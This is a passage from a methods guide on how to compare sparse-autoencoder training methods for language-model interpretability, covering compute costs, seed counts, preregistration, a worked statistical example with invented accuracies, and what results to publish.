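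| Item | H100-hours at 300 million tokens | H100-hours at 1.5 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training five runs of each method | 30 | 120 |
| Evaluating each finished autoencoder once | 20 | 20 |
| Finishing copies of each run at two earlier points | 4.5 | 18 |
| Evaluating those copies | 40 | 40 |
| Repeating the first two items on a random copy of the language model | 50 | 140 |
| Total | 144.5 | 338 |

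The first two rows are the minimum design, which takes 50 or 140 H100 hours. The next two test whether the ranking has settled, and the last is a control for what the language model learned. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the longer minimum design costs $420 and the complete one about $1,000. These figures exclude failed attempts. Chanin estimates that his whole project used two to three times the compute of the experiments he reports.

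A long training run takes about six times as much compute as an evaluation. With that ratio and the noise levels from the earlier invented example, the formula for the best number of evaluations per run gives 0.98, so one evaluation per run is enough.

Chanin ran one seed for each of the four designs in his longer experiment. Running five per design would have added 192 H100-hours, compared with the 500 to 650 he used to score checkpoints.

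A team can save compute by running the language model once and passing its activations to all ten autoencoders. Nanda notes that running the language model takes most of the compute when the autoencoders are small. Because all ten autoencoders then see the data in the same order, the error bar leaves out any effect of data order.

Before the main runs start, the team should put the following in a dated public file:

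- One main measure with its settings, such as sae-probes accuracy at $k = 5$. All other measures are secondary.
- The language model, the layer, the number of latents, and how the team will match the number of active latents.
- The ten seeds and what each one controls.
- The number of distinct activations, the number of steps and the learning-rate schedule.
- The statistical test and the smallest gain worth claiming. Five runs per method have 80% power for a gain of about two standard deviations between runs.
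- The number of tuning runs, equal for both methods and with seeds outside the ten.
- A rule for runs that crash, such as replacing them with the next seed on a list.

Suppose the ten runs give these invented accuracies:

| Method | Five runs | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.796, 0.801, 0.799, 0.804, 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.0029 |
| B | 0.806, 0.811, 0.803, 0.809, 0.811 | 0.808 | 0.0035 |

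The difference of 0.008 has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.0029^2/5 + 0.0035^2/5} \approx 0.0020$. The non-pooled t-test gives a p-value of about 0.005 and a 95% confidence interval of 0.003 to 0.013. In the permutation test, four of the 252 ways to label the runs give a gap at least this large, so the p-value is 0.016. The study could report: "After 1.5 billion tokens on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, method B scored 0.008 higher than method A on the 113 sae-probes datasets (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.013, five training runs each)." A claim about language models in general would need results from a second model.

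With the paper, the team should publish:

- The score of every run on every measure, including secondary measures on which B lost. Other researchers can use these scores to estimate the noise between runs when they plan their own studies.
- The code, the settings and the exact versions of all software libraries.
- The weights of all ten autoencoders. At the size Chanin used, with 32,768 latents, they take up about 6 gigabytes.
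- The number of runs the team started, tuned and discarded, and every departure from the plan.

### What one run can support

One long run of each method takes 24 hours of training and about four of evaluation. A group that can do only this can still make the narrower claim about the two autoencoders it trained, and it should state in the abstract that the comparison is based on one run of each method.

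A single run can also refute a general statement. One autoencoder with a high autointerpretability score on a language model with random weights shows that a high score doesn't require a trained model. A single run can also show that a result is possible, for example that an autoencoder with a certain design can reach 90% loss recovered with 20 active latents. It can't show that the design usually does so, or that the design caused the result.

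A study could instead run each method three times on 300 million tokens. This takes 30 H100-hours in total, including evaluation, about as much as the single pair of long runs. With three runs per method, a permutation test can't give a p-value below 0.10, and the result applies to the shorter training length, but the runs give a first estimate of how much results vary between seeds.

Experiments on artificial data take even less compute, and the true features are known. Chanin's autoencoders on SynthSAEBench took 20 to 30 minutes each, so training two methods with five seeds each takes at most five H100-hours. A group could run all ten, add one long run of each method on a real language model, and report the two comparisons as separate claims. If it also publishes its code and settings, another group can do more language-model runs with new seeds and add them to the first pair.
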